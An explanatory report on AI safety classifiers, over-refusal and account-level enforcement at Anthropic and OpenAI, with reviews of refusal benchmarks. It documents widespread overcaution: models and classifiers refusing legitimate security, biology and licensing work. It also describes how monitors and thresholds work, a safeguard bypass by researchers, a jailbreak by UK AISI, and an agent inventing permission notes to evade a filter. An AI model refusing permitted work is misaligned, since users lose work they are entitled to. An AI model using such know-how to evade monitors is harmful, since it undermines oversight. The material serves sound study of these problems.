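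Most refusals can be mistakes even when a classifier's false-positive rate is low. If 100 of a million security questions are harmful, a classifier that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless questions will refuse 10,098 requests. Of those refusals, 9,999 will be mistakes, so the chance that a refused user asked for something dangerous is about 1%.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a retrained biology classifier reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If the new classifier is right to allow those requests, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks in the sample were unnecessary. Many came from people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork.

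On June 12, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and returned it on July 1 with a new cyber classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging than the old one did.

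It is unclear how much safety Anthropic gained by accepting those extra false positives. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including weaker ones, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. One of those weaker models was Opus 4.8, which receives such requests when the new classifier blocks them. The classifier may still help if the technique would have been a first step toward something more serious, and it was part of the effort that got Fable 5 back into use.

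By September, Anthropic had reported that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Fable 5.1 also lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities.

Independent tests can measure mistaken refusals more directly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* sends the model harmless multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects and measures the share it refuses, with Opus 4.8 as a control. Every refusal is an error, so that share is the false-positive rate for those questions. However, exam questions are not typical of what people ask, and the results can go out of date quickly because Anthropic can adjust the classifier without changing the model.

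### Who pays for a refusal

In June, Anthropic didn't charge for refusals that arrived before any output. It now charges for them if the category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`. These early refusals are still free if the category is `cyber` or `general_harms`, or if there is no category. If a classifier interrupts an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, whatever the category.

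Refusal charges can matter for an agent that has to send a long history. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a biology refusal on a 200,000-token prompt would cost $2 without caching discounts, and three identical attempts would cost $6. The same attempts would be free if the category were "cyber". In both cases, the customer also pays for any answer from the fallback model, although Anthropic credits the cost of loading the conversation into that model's cache. Unbilled refusals now count toward the customer's rate limit, which they did not in June.

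As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for refusals in these three categories to deter large-scale probing, and says it chose them because their false positives are low. The developer documentation refers to low volumes of false positives, while the help page for users refers to the lowest rates. A rarely used category can have a low volume of false positives and still be wrong often. For example, if frontier_llm produced 1,000 refusals and 400 were mistakes, it would have far fewer false positives than a cyber classifier that made 10,000 mistakes in 100,000 refusals. But a frontier_llm refusal, which the customer pays for, would be four times as likely to be a mistake.

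The definition of a false positive matters even more for biology. Anthropic's classifier is meant to block professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design, because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. Refusing a vaccine researcher therefore doesn't count as a false positive under Anthropic's definition, even if the research is legitimate, and the researcher has to pay for the refusal. Anthropic illustrates how close the two uses can be with captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

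Charging for refusals makes sense as a deterrent to someone who sends thousands of variations of a forbidden request. But an honest researcher's program may also send the same request several times because it retries automatically. Anthropic could charge only after repeated refusals, which would still deter the abuser without billing the researcher for one mistake. Developers can limit the cost by never retrying a refused request on the same model. Anthropic already advises against such retries because they usually result in another refusal.

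### Dual-use security work and verified users

The company that wanted to test its own web server could also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which can lift some of the blocks on cybersecurity work in Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic divides the blocked work into two groups. According to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data on a large scale, have little or no legitimate defensive purpose. High-risk dual uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or developing offensive security tools, are things that defenders also need to do. Anthropic blocks both by default. It can lift the dual-use blocks for organizations through the program, but the prohibited uses stay blocked for everyone.

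Attackers and defenders write the same exploits, so the program relies on information about the customer, not just the text. It is free, and Anthropic aims to decide within two business days. Researchers like Tim Becker, whose Claude Code sessions suddenly stopped working, might be able to resume work through the program.

The program covers Opus and Sonnet but not Fable 5, so fallback is especially useful to verified companies. When Fable 5 refuses the company's exploit request, the request can go to Opus 4.8, which can do dual-use work that it would refuse if the company weren't verified. Opus is less capable than Fable 5, but the company can still test its server. For biology, Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards.

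The "cyber" category doesn't show whether a refused request was for a prohibited use or a dual use. An agent therefore can't tell whether verification would help, and may send someone to fill in an application for work that Anthropic never permits. Separate categories for the two would fix this. Attackers could also use them to see which requests came closer to being acceptable, but Anthropic already publishes examples of both kinds, so they would learn little.

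Verification also has limits. Customers have to let Anthropic retain their data, which may conflict with a security firm's promises to its clients. A firm that normally allows no retention can set up a separate workspace for this work. The program is not available through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Approval covers only one organization's account, so a researcher who switches from an employer's account to a personal one will get the same refusals as before. An agent or its user should check which account sent the request before appealing.

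## How OpenAI moves from stopping a request to restricting an account

When Claude Fable 5 refuses a question about an exploit, the user can usually get an answer from a weaker model and carry on. OpenAI also keeps track of an account's past requests. If enough of those about cybersecurity or biology look suspicious, OpenAI can slow down all of the account's requests, warn its owner or cut off access to a model. A program that treats each stop as a separate event can therefore bring its account closer to these restrictions without detecting it.

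### From a delay to a lost account

OpenAI has five main responses to suspected misuse in these two subjects:

| Response | What the user or program sees | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Extra check | A slower answer, sometimes with a notice | One request, or every request for a while |
| Withheld content | "This content can't be shown", or no text at all | One answer |
| "cyber_policy" error | An API error, sometimes partway through a stream | One request, or all access to the model |
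| Warning | An email or other notice | Nothing yet |
| Loss of access | An error on every request to the model | One end user or the whole organization |

During an extra check, OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer until it has examined the whole response. It then starts streaming the answer if it passes and sends the user nothing if it fails. This is slower than interrupting a stream, but it doesn't leave an agent with half a file.

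The later steps differ for biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organization that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organization loses access to the model. For cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company temporarily removes access when suspicious activity "exceeds defined thresholds", and customers who need it back before seven days have passed can contact support. A biology customer therefore has about a week to find the cause of the problem before losing access, while a cybersecurity customer may spend that week without the model.

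For most organizations, the "cyber_policy" error means that OpenAI has suspended their access. For customers whose agreements prevent OpenAI from retaining their data, it can also mean that OpenAI has blocked a single request. An agent that receives the error can't tell from the code alone whether only that request failed or all requests will fail for days. A company with many users can find out without sending a test request, because its other users' ordinary requests will also fail if it has lost access.

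### Why OpenAI counts requests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why OpenAI looks beyond single requests. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on February 5, 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its system for rating dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded that the most serious attacks are campaigns made up of many separate actions, and that it should assess risk across the whole campaign. For example, a network scan could be part of an attack or a routine audit, and the steps that follow may show which.

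Two programs monitored the model's conversations. A fast classifier picked out anything related to cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model decided whether it was dangerous. Both harmful actions and "high-risk dual use", such as complex exploitation techniques, counted as dangerous. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on a deliberately difficult set of examples:

| What it checked | Share of dangerous examples it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
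|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About three in four flags on answers were therefore mistakes. The rate on ordinary traffic could be quite different, because the test used borderline requests and past attacks that had fooled an earlier version. OpenAI accepted many false positives to miss fewer dangerous exchanges.

The monitor still missed some requests. In about ten hours, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests when the attacker could try each one 200 times. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 0.75% chance, and an attacker limited to five attempts would succeed 3.7% of the time. Some requests are easier to get through than others, so the actual success rate for five attempts would be higher. But an attack that needs hundreds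 of attempts is much easier to stop by counting the attempts than by judging each one perfectly.

Counting flags is less useful for distinguishing attackers from defenders. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of a web developer's requests and 30% of a penetration tester's, whose job is to break into clients' systems with permission. After 100 requests each, the developer would have about one flag and the tester about 30, which is about as many as an attacker might have. More data won't separate the tester from the attacker, because the flags come from the kind of work they both do. OpenAI acknowledged this, calling account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained", and launched a program for verified defenders on the same day as the model.

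### One user's requests and everyone's access

When a company builds a product on OpenAI's API, all its customers' requests reach OpenAI from one organization. To let OpenAI tell those customers apart, the company can attach a safety identifier to each request, a string that is always the same for the same person. If one customer's activity crosses the cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI can then suspend that customer alone, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organization, and it doesn't promise the same review and warnings.

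OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. *How to incorporate a safety identifier* suggests hashing the user's email address or username, which turns it into a code that is hard to reverse. With a plain hash, anyone who has a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match. Adding a secret key before hashing prevents this. A session ID can serve as the identifier for visitors who haven't logged in, though a visitor who starts a new session would then look like a new person.

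OpenAI's *Safety best practices* presents identifiers as a way to keep one person's misuse from disrupting everyone else. They work only if the company sending them uses them consistently. OpenAI doesn't carry them over between its APIs, so a product that generates both text and images has to send the same string to each. If ten employees share one login, they also share one identifier and any suspension applied to it.

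The consequences for an individual can be more permanent in biology and chemistry. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the person's identifier from its models, and every later request returns an "identifier blocked" error. OpenAI says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. The company running the app could get around the block by assigning the person a new identifier, but OpenAI asks it to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A biology student blocked by mistake would have no obvious way to regain access, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on imperfect classifiers.

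### A shared coding agent that retries

Suppose a company sells a coding agent to 500 customers through one OpenAI organization and sends no safety identifiers. One customer asks for an exploit to test their own server, and OpenAI blocks the request. The agent's software treats the error like a network failure and sends the request four more times. That afternoon, three other customers do similar security work, and the agent makes five attempts for each of them too.

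Four people have each made one request, but OpenAI has received 20 because the software retried automatically. Suppose OpenAI restricted an account after 20 suspicious requests in a day, a figure invented for this example. All 500 customers could then lose access. Without the retries, OpenAI would have received four requests. If identifiers had let OpenAI apply the same threshold to each customer separately, no customer would have had more than five requests counted against them.

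OpenAI documents that it has thresholds, that an organization can lose access by exceeding them, and that identifiers can confine the loss to one user. It doesn't publish the thresholds or specify whether an identical request counts again when a program resends it. The claim that each retry counts is therefore an inference, and OpenAI could instead count duplicates only once.

Some evidence supports the inference. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page on safety checks listed a high volume of recent, potentially risky requests as one trigger. Once triggered, the checks could run on every request from the account, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology, and new risky activity could extend them. The current page omits these details, so the rules may have changed. It is still safer for a developer to assume that retries count, because resending a blocked request unchanged is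 unlikely to work and could lose them a week's access.

Extra checks can also lead programs to send duplicates by accident. Many programs resend a request if they get no response within a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds. If OpenAI is still checking the first copy, the program may submit several copies of a request that already looks suspicious. A longer time limit for these models would prevent this, as would pausing the task instead of resending the request.

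After a "cyber_policy" error, the agent should stop sending that request, record which user it came from and let other users' work continue if they still have access. If output was stopped for recitation, one retry is reasonable. OpenAI also stops agents whose own actions look mistaken, and its *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers not to retry those workflows automatically.

### The week GPT-5.3-Codex turned into GPT-5.2

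OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex disclosed that OpenAI would also send some suspicious requests to a less capable model. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, soon had requests rerouted this way without being able to tell.

On February 12, 2026, a week after the launch, a Codex subscriber who had been working since the morning noticed that the agent had become much slower and felt different. In the Hacker News post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the subscriber describes turning on detailed logging and finding GPT-5.2 listed as the model for a completed response. Codex had shown no error or refusal. The rerouting later happened again even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI.

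Monitors for suspicious cyber activity triggered the rerouting, but OpenAI wrongly flagged some users, reportedly because of a bug. OpenAI appears to have fixed the bug quickly, and those users did not have to do anything to get GPT-5.3-Codex back.

In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reposted what appears to be a reply from OpenAI staff. The reply said that people could regain access to the model by verifying their identity, and that notices would be added to every version of Codex. The same user accused OpenAI of using "false triggers about cybersecurity" to take the model away from people who already had it. Verification was a poor remedy for people affected by the bug, since they would have to hand over identity documents to correct OpenAI's mistake.

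OpenAI was more open about this policy than Anthropic was about Fable 5's weakened answers four months later. It announced on launch day that it might reroute requests, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that its safeguards might affect legitimate developers while the company adjusted its classifiers. But developers couldn't tell from these general warnings whether a different model had written a particular piece of code, so someone comparing models could have recorded GPT-5.2's mistakes as GPT-5.3-Codex's.

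The same month, OpenAI updated Codex's command-line program. Version 0.102.0 added a "model/rerouted" notification that other programs can detect, a warning when a safety check causes a downgrade, and a way to report over-refusals. An agent can now record a model switch when it happens, instead of relying on a user to notice that something feels wrong.

Visible rerouting didn't make the classifier more accurate. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's guide, collected reports of false positives that continued into April. One user was reorganizing the interface of their own program, which involved no security work, and another was entering a machine-learning competition. The guide also described account-level rerouting, in which repeated flags sent all of a user's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. Verification might restore the better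 model for the person reorganizing an interface, but it would be an odd requirement for that kind of work.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began letting Codex users choose what happens when a request needs an extra check. They can wait for the check or retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model that doesn't use these checks. OpenAI promised that this option would not switch models silently. This is similar to Anthropic's fallback, but the user decides whether a quick answer is worth the loss in quality.

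### What the notice tells the user

OpenAI also changed how it describes these checks. The older banner read, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk." People who saw it could reasonably think OpenAI had examined their conversations and found several offenses. The newer notice says only that a request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that the notice does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

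The new wording is fairer to people whom the classifier flags by mistake, but it no longer suggests that the account's history was the cause, as "multiple flags" did. Under the account-level checks that OpenAI described earlier, a user's security questions could trigger the new notice the next day, when the user asks for help with a web page's colors. The user might then reword the question about colors several times, which could not help. OpenAI could avoid both the unfairness and the confusion by explaining in the notice that recent activity, rather than this request, triggered the check.

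If OpenAI withholds an answer, it advises users to check the request against its usage policies. If the policies allow the request, users can try again with a narrower scope and only the context needed to explain what they want. OpenAI suggests that cybersecurity requests focus on finding, preventing or repairing a problem and omit unnecessary exploit details, and that biology requests focus on safety, prevention or analysis and omit unnecessary procedures. It also warns that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed.

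Narrowing a request changes what the model has to provide, which rewording may not do. Suppose a company suspects a flaw in its login page and asks for a working attack to confirm it. If the company wants to repair the page, it can instead ask whether the code is vulnerable, how to fix it and how to test the fix. The answer would then give the company what it needs and contain less that an attacker could use.

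*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* suggests replacing "Find vulnerabilities in the auth module" with a request to review the module for weaknesses "so we can fix them before release", focusing on a standard list of common web flaws. The list narrows the task, but an attacker could easily copy the stated purpose, so a classifier shouldn't give it much weight. The guide also suggests a standing note in the project's files that all its security code is for defense. That is reasonable if the project's owner writes it and it is true. An agent that adds such a note after a refusal, without knowing whether it is true, is inventing a permission to get past a safeguard.

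If narrowing the request fails and it is clearly harmless or authorized, the user can appeal to OpenAI's support team. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model and product, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task without passwords or other sensitive data. An agent can save most of this automatically when the request is stopped, which would be more useful than trying again.

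### Verified access for security work

Some defenders can't narrow their requests, because a penetration test may require a working exploit. OpenAI created Trusted Access for Cyber for these defenders in February 2026. Like Anthropic's verification program, it considers who is asking, because the purpose of a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" (OpenAI's example) isn't clear from its wording.

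OpenAI expanded the program in August and divided it into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from leading models across the industry. The tiers now work as follows:

| Access | Who can get it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everyone | Nothing; the usual safeguards apply |
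| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most defenders use Blue for work such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches. Red is for penetration testing and developing exploits. GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval on top of Red. OpenAI rates that model "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above "High".

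Individuals who want Blue have to verify their identity, pay for an eligible plan and protect their account with a physical security key. The key makes sense because anyone who took over an approved account would also get fewer refusals. These requirements are harder for an independent researcher to meet than for a company, and individuals can't apply for Red.

Approval doesn't change anything until someone turns Daybreak on, and the setting depends on the model and product. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Sol, so a security team using Blue will meet the standard safeguards again if it upgrades. In the API, GPT-6.1 Terra uses standard refusals unless the team is approved for Red and the request names that tier. An agent working for a verified team should therefore check the model, the project and the Daybreak setting before it concludes that a task is forbidden. Even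 with Red, some safeguards remain, and OpenAI prohibits testing systems without the owner's permission.

Daybreak also wouldn't solve the problem for the company with 500 customers, because OpenAI limits approval to internal work and forbids companies from extending it to their customers. OpenAI has a separate partner program for products that serve outsiders. The company could get approval to test its own servers, but it would have to keep that work in a different project from its customers' traffic. Customers who need exploits would have to apply for access themselves. For its other customers, the company can reduce the risk of a shared suspension by sending safety identifiers and turning off automatic retries after a "cyber_policy" error.

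## What refusal benchmarks count and which reasons they leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic can see which of their classifiers stopped a request. Outside researchers often have only the model's reply, and most of their benchmarks label it either answered or refused. The refusal rate depends heavily on how the judge recognizes a refusal, whether stops by filters count, and how partial answers are labeled. The benchmarks also test some reasons for refusing much more thoroughly than others, and copyright is among the least tested.

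### How an over-refusal benchmark works

To measure over-refusal, researchers collect prompts that look harmful but are acceptable, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). They send each prompt to a model, and a judge labels the reply. The judge may be a person, another language model or a check for phrases such as "I cannot". The over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model refuses, so a model that refuses 20 of 250 prompts has a rate of 8%.

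Different methods of counting refusals can give very different rates for the same replies. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared a list of refusal phrases with a pair of language-model judges on 7,664 prompts, some of them harmful. The list put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, but the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, the list found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because Opus declines in a conversational tone that the list misses. GPT-5 mini therefore refuses nearly five times as often as Opus 5 by the phrase list, but less than twice as often by the judges' labels.

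A classifier that detects unsafe text will miss over-refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal to answer a harmless question is itself harmless text, so the classifier labels it safe.

The usual definition of over-refusal also excludes some needless stops. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge, GPT-5.1, to look for denials of a query that "sounds harmful but is actually benign". A request to add the GPL to a project doesn't sound harmful, so there would be no reason to include it in a benchmark built on this definition. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses a broader definition, the refusal of any benign task, however sensitive the text. Refusing to copy a license would qualify, but the study's five tasks, which include translation and sentiment analysis, don't test for it.

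### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the first dedicated over-refusal benchmark, is small and written by hand. It contains 25 safe prompts of each of ten types. Some use words with a second, violent meaning, and others ask about video games, definitions, historical events or nonsensical forms of discrimination. Two types concern privacy, with questions about public figures and fictional characters. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. One version of Mistral 7B came close to answering everything, refusing almost none of the safe prompts and complying with even the most unsafe ones.

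Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4%, or 16 prompts. Of these, 15 were about privacy, and 13 of those 15 concerned fictional people, as in a question about James Bond's social security number. This breakdown shows a specific fault that OpenAI could fix without changing anything else. The overall rate alone would suggest that GPT-4 is mildly cautious in general.

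OR-Bench (2024) applied the same approach on a much larger scale, with 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Its judge sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer alternatives without answering the question. According to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), OR-Bench found that, across 32 models, those that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse acceptable ones more often.

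### Current scores and the classifier's share

In August 2026, Jordan sent the prompts from these and several newer benchmarks to six models, once each. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. Jordan also used the API's own data to record when a provider's classifier had stopped a request. Only Claude Opus 5 had a substantial share of such stops:

| Benchmark | Acceptable prompts | Opus 5, stopped by classifier | Opus 5, refused in text | Other five models, refused in text |
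|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4–2.8% |
| CoCoNot | 149 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0–1.3% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.6–5.7% |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 10.1% | 2.2% | 2.7–11.9% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 17.4% | 6.2% | 7.0–32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 13.0% | 15.7% | 15.2–45.2% |

XSTest and CoCoNot are now too easy to separate these models. FalseReject and OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of OR-Bench, still can.

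On OR-Bench-Hard, Opus 5 has the lowest over-refusal rate of the six models, 6.2%, if only the replies are counted. Including the classifier's stops raises its rate to 23.6%, the third highest. It would stay third even if every block that Jordan recorded for the other models had occurred on this benchmark. Someone choosing a model for an agent needs the combined rate, because the agent gets no answer either way. To reduce that rate, developers need separate figures for the model's refusals and the classifier's stops, since retraining the model would leave nearly three quarters of these refusals in place.

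Ignoring classifiers distorts the results for harmful prompts too. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, Opus 5 refused in text 59.7% of the time, compared with 98.4% for Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5. Counting only these refusals makes Opus 5 look far less safe, but its classifier stopped another 34.6% of requests, which brings its total to 94.3%.

Jordan's data show whether a model or a classifier stopped a prompt, but not why. Evaluators could often get the reason without another judge, because Anthropic's API returns a category with most classifier refusals. If they saved this field, they could report biology and cybersecurity stops separately.

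Repeating a refused prompt seldom changes the result. Jordan sent each refused prompt outside the harmful sets four more times, and 2% to 15% of these prompts, depending on the model, got both answers and refusals. These shares are rough, since a looser rule for cases where the judges disagreed raises them to 22% to 34%. Still, most written refusals seem to depend on the prompt, just as many of Gemini's recitation stops depend on the document. An agent therefore seems to gain little from automatic retries.

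Low over-refusal rates on text don't guarantee low rates on other kinds of input. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests how models that take audio as input respond to requests that only seem harmful. Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of these requests on average, and Qwen3-Omni 48.8%. Rates fell for all models when the researchers also described the background in writing, which suggests that the models had missed or misread context in the sound.

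### Biology prompts that differ only in the target

General benchmarks contain few requests from working scientists. Weidener and colleagues wrote 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set differ only in their target. One set asks for a molecule that binds to a human receptor, then to a tuberculosis protein, then to a bacterial toxin under strict US controls. The researchers call these levels benign, borderline and dual-use. In May 2026 they sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models.

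They measured how well each model separates the levels with Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. A model that refuses all of the first and none of the second scores 1, while one that refuses both equally often scores 0. Five of the models show how little the refusal rate alone reveals:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Youden's J | Dual-use prompts partly answered |
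|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 64.3% |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts overall, but refused questions about ordinary human proteins almost as often as questions about toxins. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6 but no more dual-use prompts, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. These rates cover the whole service, including any filters. Newer models have since replaced these versions of Claude, and Anthropic has retrained the biology classifier it uses on Fable 5.

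The rates also varied widely by task. Anthropic's four models together refused 10.1% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing enzymes. A laboratory that only predicts protein structures would learn little from the average of 43.8%.

Youden's J counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, which is debatable because those prompts describe legitimate research. Weidener and colleagues therefore also wrote 15 prompts with no defensive or medical purpose, which any well-aligned model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused them in 96% of attempts. If these prompts replace the dual-use ones in the formula, Gemini's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92. Gemini almost always refuses obviously dangerous requests but usually gives partial answers to ambiguous ones. Whether that is a failure depends on what the partial answers contain.

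RefusalBench also assigns each refusal one of 16 reasons, including privacy and copyright. For Anthropic's models, 99.8% of refusals were assigned "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a policy filter with a few standard refusals. But their method automatically assigns that reason to any response that a content filter stopped, and on the 15 prompts that every model should refuse, all of Anthropic's refusals were filter stops. If the same was true of the main test, "safety policy" shows only that a filter stopped the response, not whether it did so because of pathogens or something else.

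### Cyber defenders and agents

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, used real requests instead of invented ones. They analyzed 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the work was authorized, so every refusal was a mistake. The three models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, with large differences between tasks:

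| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

The models are from 2024, so the rates are out of date. The pattern may last longer, because defenders still have to discuss the same techniques as attackers.

The models refused prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.7 times as often as other prompts. However, the reported rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained such words and that these accounted for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals need another explanation. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals better from embeddings, which are numerical representations of a prompt's meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the embeddings scored 0.83, whereas the security words and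 claims of authorization together scored 0.57. The models seem to have refused requests because they resembled harmful ones in meaning, whatever their wording.

Telling the model that the work was authorized seemed to make it refuse more often. Prompts with phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" had a refusal rate of 21.8%, compared with 11.6% for the rest. People may mention authorization more often when a request is sensitive, but that would explain only part of the difference, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the claims from the same requests. A developer who adds "you are authorized to do security work" to an agent's instructions should therefore test whether the sentence helps.

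*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests judging a request on five factors instead: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, the risk of that attack, the technical complexity, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such help. None of these depends on a claim of permission, which an attacker can also make.

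A moderate refusal rate can stop an agent from finishing a long task. Suppose an agent has to analyze malware and then secure the affected system, and is refused at the rates Campbell and colleagues measured. If the two refusals are independent and the agent doesn't retry, it will complete both steps only 37% of the time. They tested single messages, so the 37% figure is an illustration and not one of their results.

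Direct measurements of over-refusal by agents are still scarce. Weidener and colleagues cite ABLE, a test of agents using protein-design software, in which three of six leading models refused every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, detects refusals sensibly. It checks for a "content_filter" code from the provider and for refusal phrases, and it ignores those phrases if the agent calls a tool in the same turn, since an agent may apologize and carry on working. But it combines filter stops and written refusals into one rate.

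### Which reasons the benchmarks cover

Few of these benchmarks could detect the mistakes that users of Gemini and Claude reported with licenses and leases. The table compares their coverage of the four reasons for a stop:

| Benchmark | Copyright | Privacy | Policy violations | Dangerous capabilities | How it divides results | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | No | Yes, two types | Discrimination | No separate type | Ten prompt types | Text |
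| OR-Bench | No separate category | Yes | Yes | No separate category | Ten categories | Text |
| CoCoNot | Within safety | Within safety | Within safety | Within safety | Five categories | Text |
| Jordan's comparison | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on the benchmark | Yes | Yes | By benchmark, not reason | Text and classifier stops, separately |
| RefusalBench | Only as a label for refusals | Only as a label for refusals | No | Biology | Risk level, task and reason | Text and filter stops, combined |
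| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | No | No | No | Cybersecurity | Task | Text |

RefusalBench's judges can record that a model cited copyright, but the benchmark includes no requests for a harmless copy of an existing text, so it doesn't test whether models refuse them.

Tests of whether models refuse to copy protected text are easier to find. Von Recum and colleagues note that 100 of HarmBench's 510 harmful requests concern copyright. Like the tests on song lyrics, these requests can't show whether a model also blocks the GPL. Testers could easily assemble a matching set of acceptable requests from open-source licenses, old books and documents they wrote themselves.

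XSTest's privacy questions also leave out common cases, such as users asking for their own account number or a colleague's work schedule. The questions are about presidents and James Bond instead. Tests of agents with private data include some of these missing cases, though few of their designers would call them over-refusal benchmarks.

### Sorting refusals by reason

To report results by reason, a benchmark needs a list of reasons. Von Recum and colleagues start by separating what a model cannot do from what it should not do. Their 16 categories include labels for unclear cases and replies that aren't refusals, and one for refusals that follow a developer's instructions. The other 13 are as follows:

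| Should not | Cannot |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | The model can't handle the format, such as audio |
| Hazardous information | The task is beyond its skill |
| Intellectual property | The event happened after its training |
| Privacy | Nobody knows the answer |
| Content unsuitable for work, including racist or violent material | The fact was missing from its training data |
| | The user left out necessary context |
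| | The question asks for a personal opinion or preference |
| | The request makes no sense |

An evaluator who counts "I can't open that link" as a refusal will overstate how cautious the model is, because the model hasn't withheld anything because of the content. The reason can also determine whether the user can fix the problem. A user can supply missing context, but no amount of context makes a stranger's private phone number acceptable to share.

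The scheme also lists an exception for transforming text that the user provides. For example, if a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for the names and phone numbers as a spreadsheet, the model is right to comply. The developers who had Gemini's output stopped when working with their own leases were asking for much the same thing. A benchmark could include such requests to test whether a model or filter accounts for where the text came from.

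CoCoNot, the dataset that Brahman and colleagues introduced in *The Art of Saying No* (2024), has five broad types of request that a model shouldn't simply carry out:

- Incomplete requests lack information or assume something false.
- Unsupported requests need an ability that the model lacks, such as browsing the web.
- Indeterminate requests have no definite answer.
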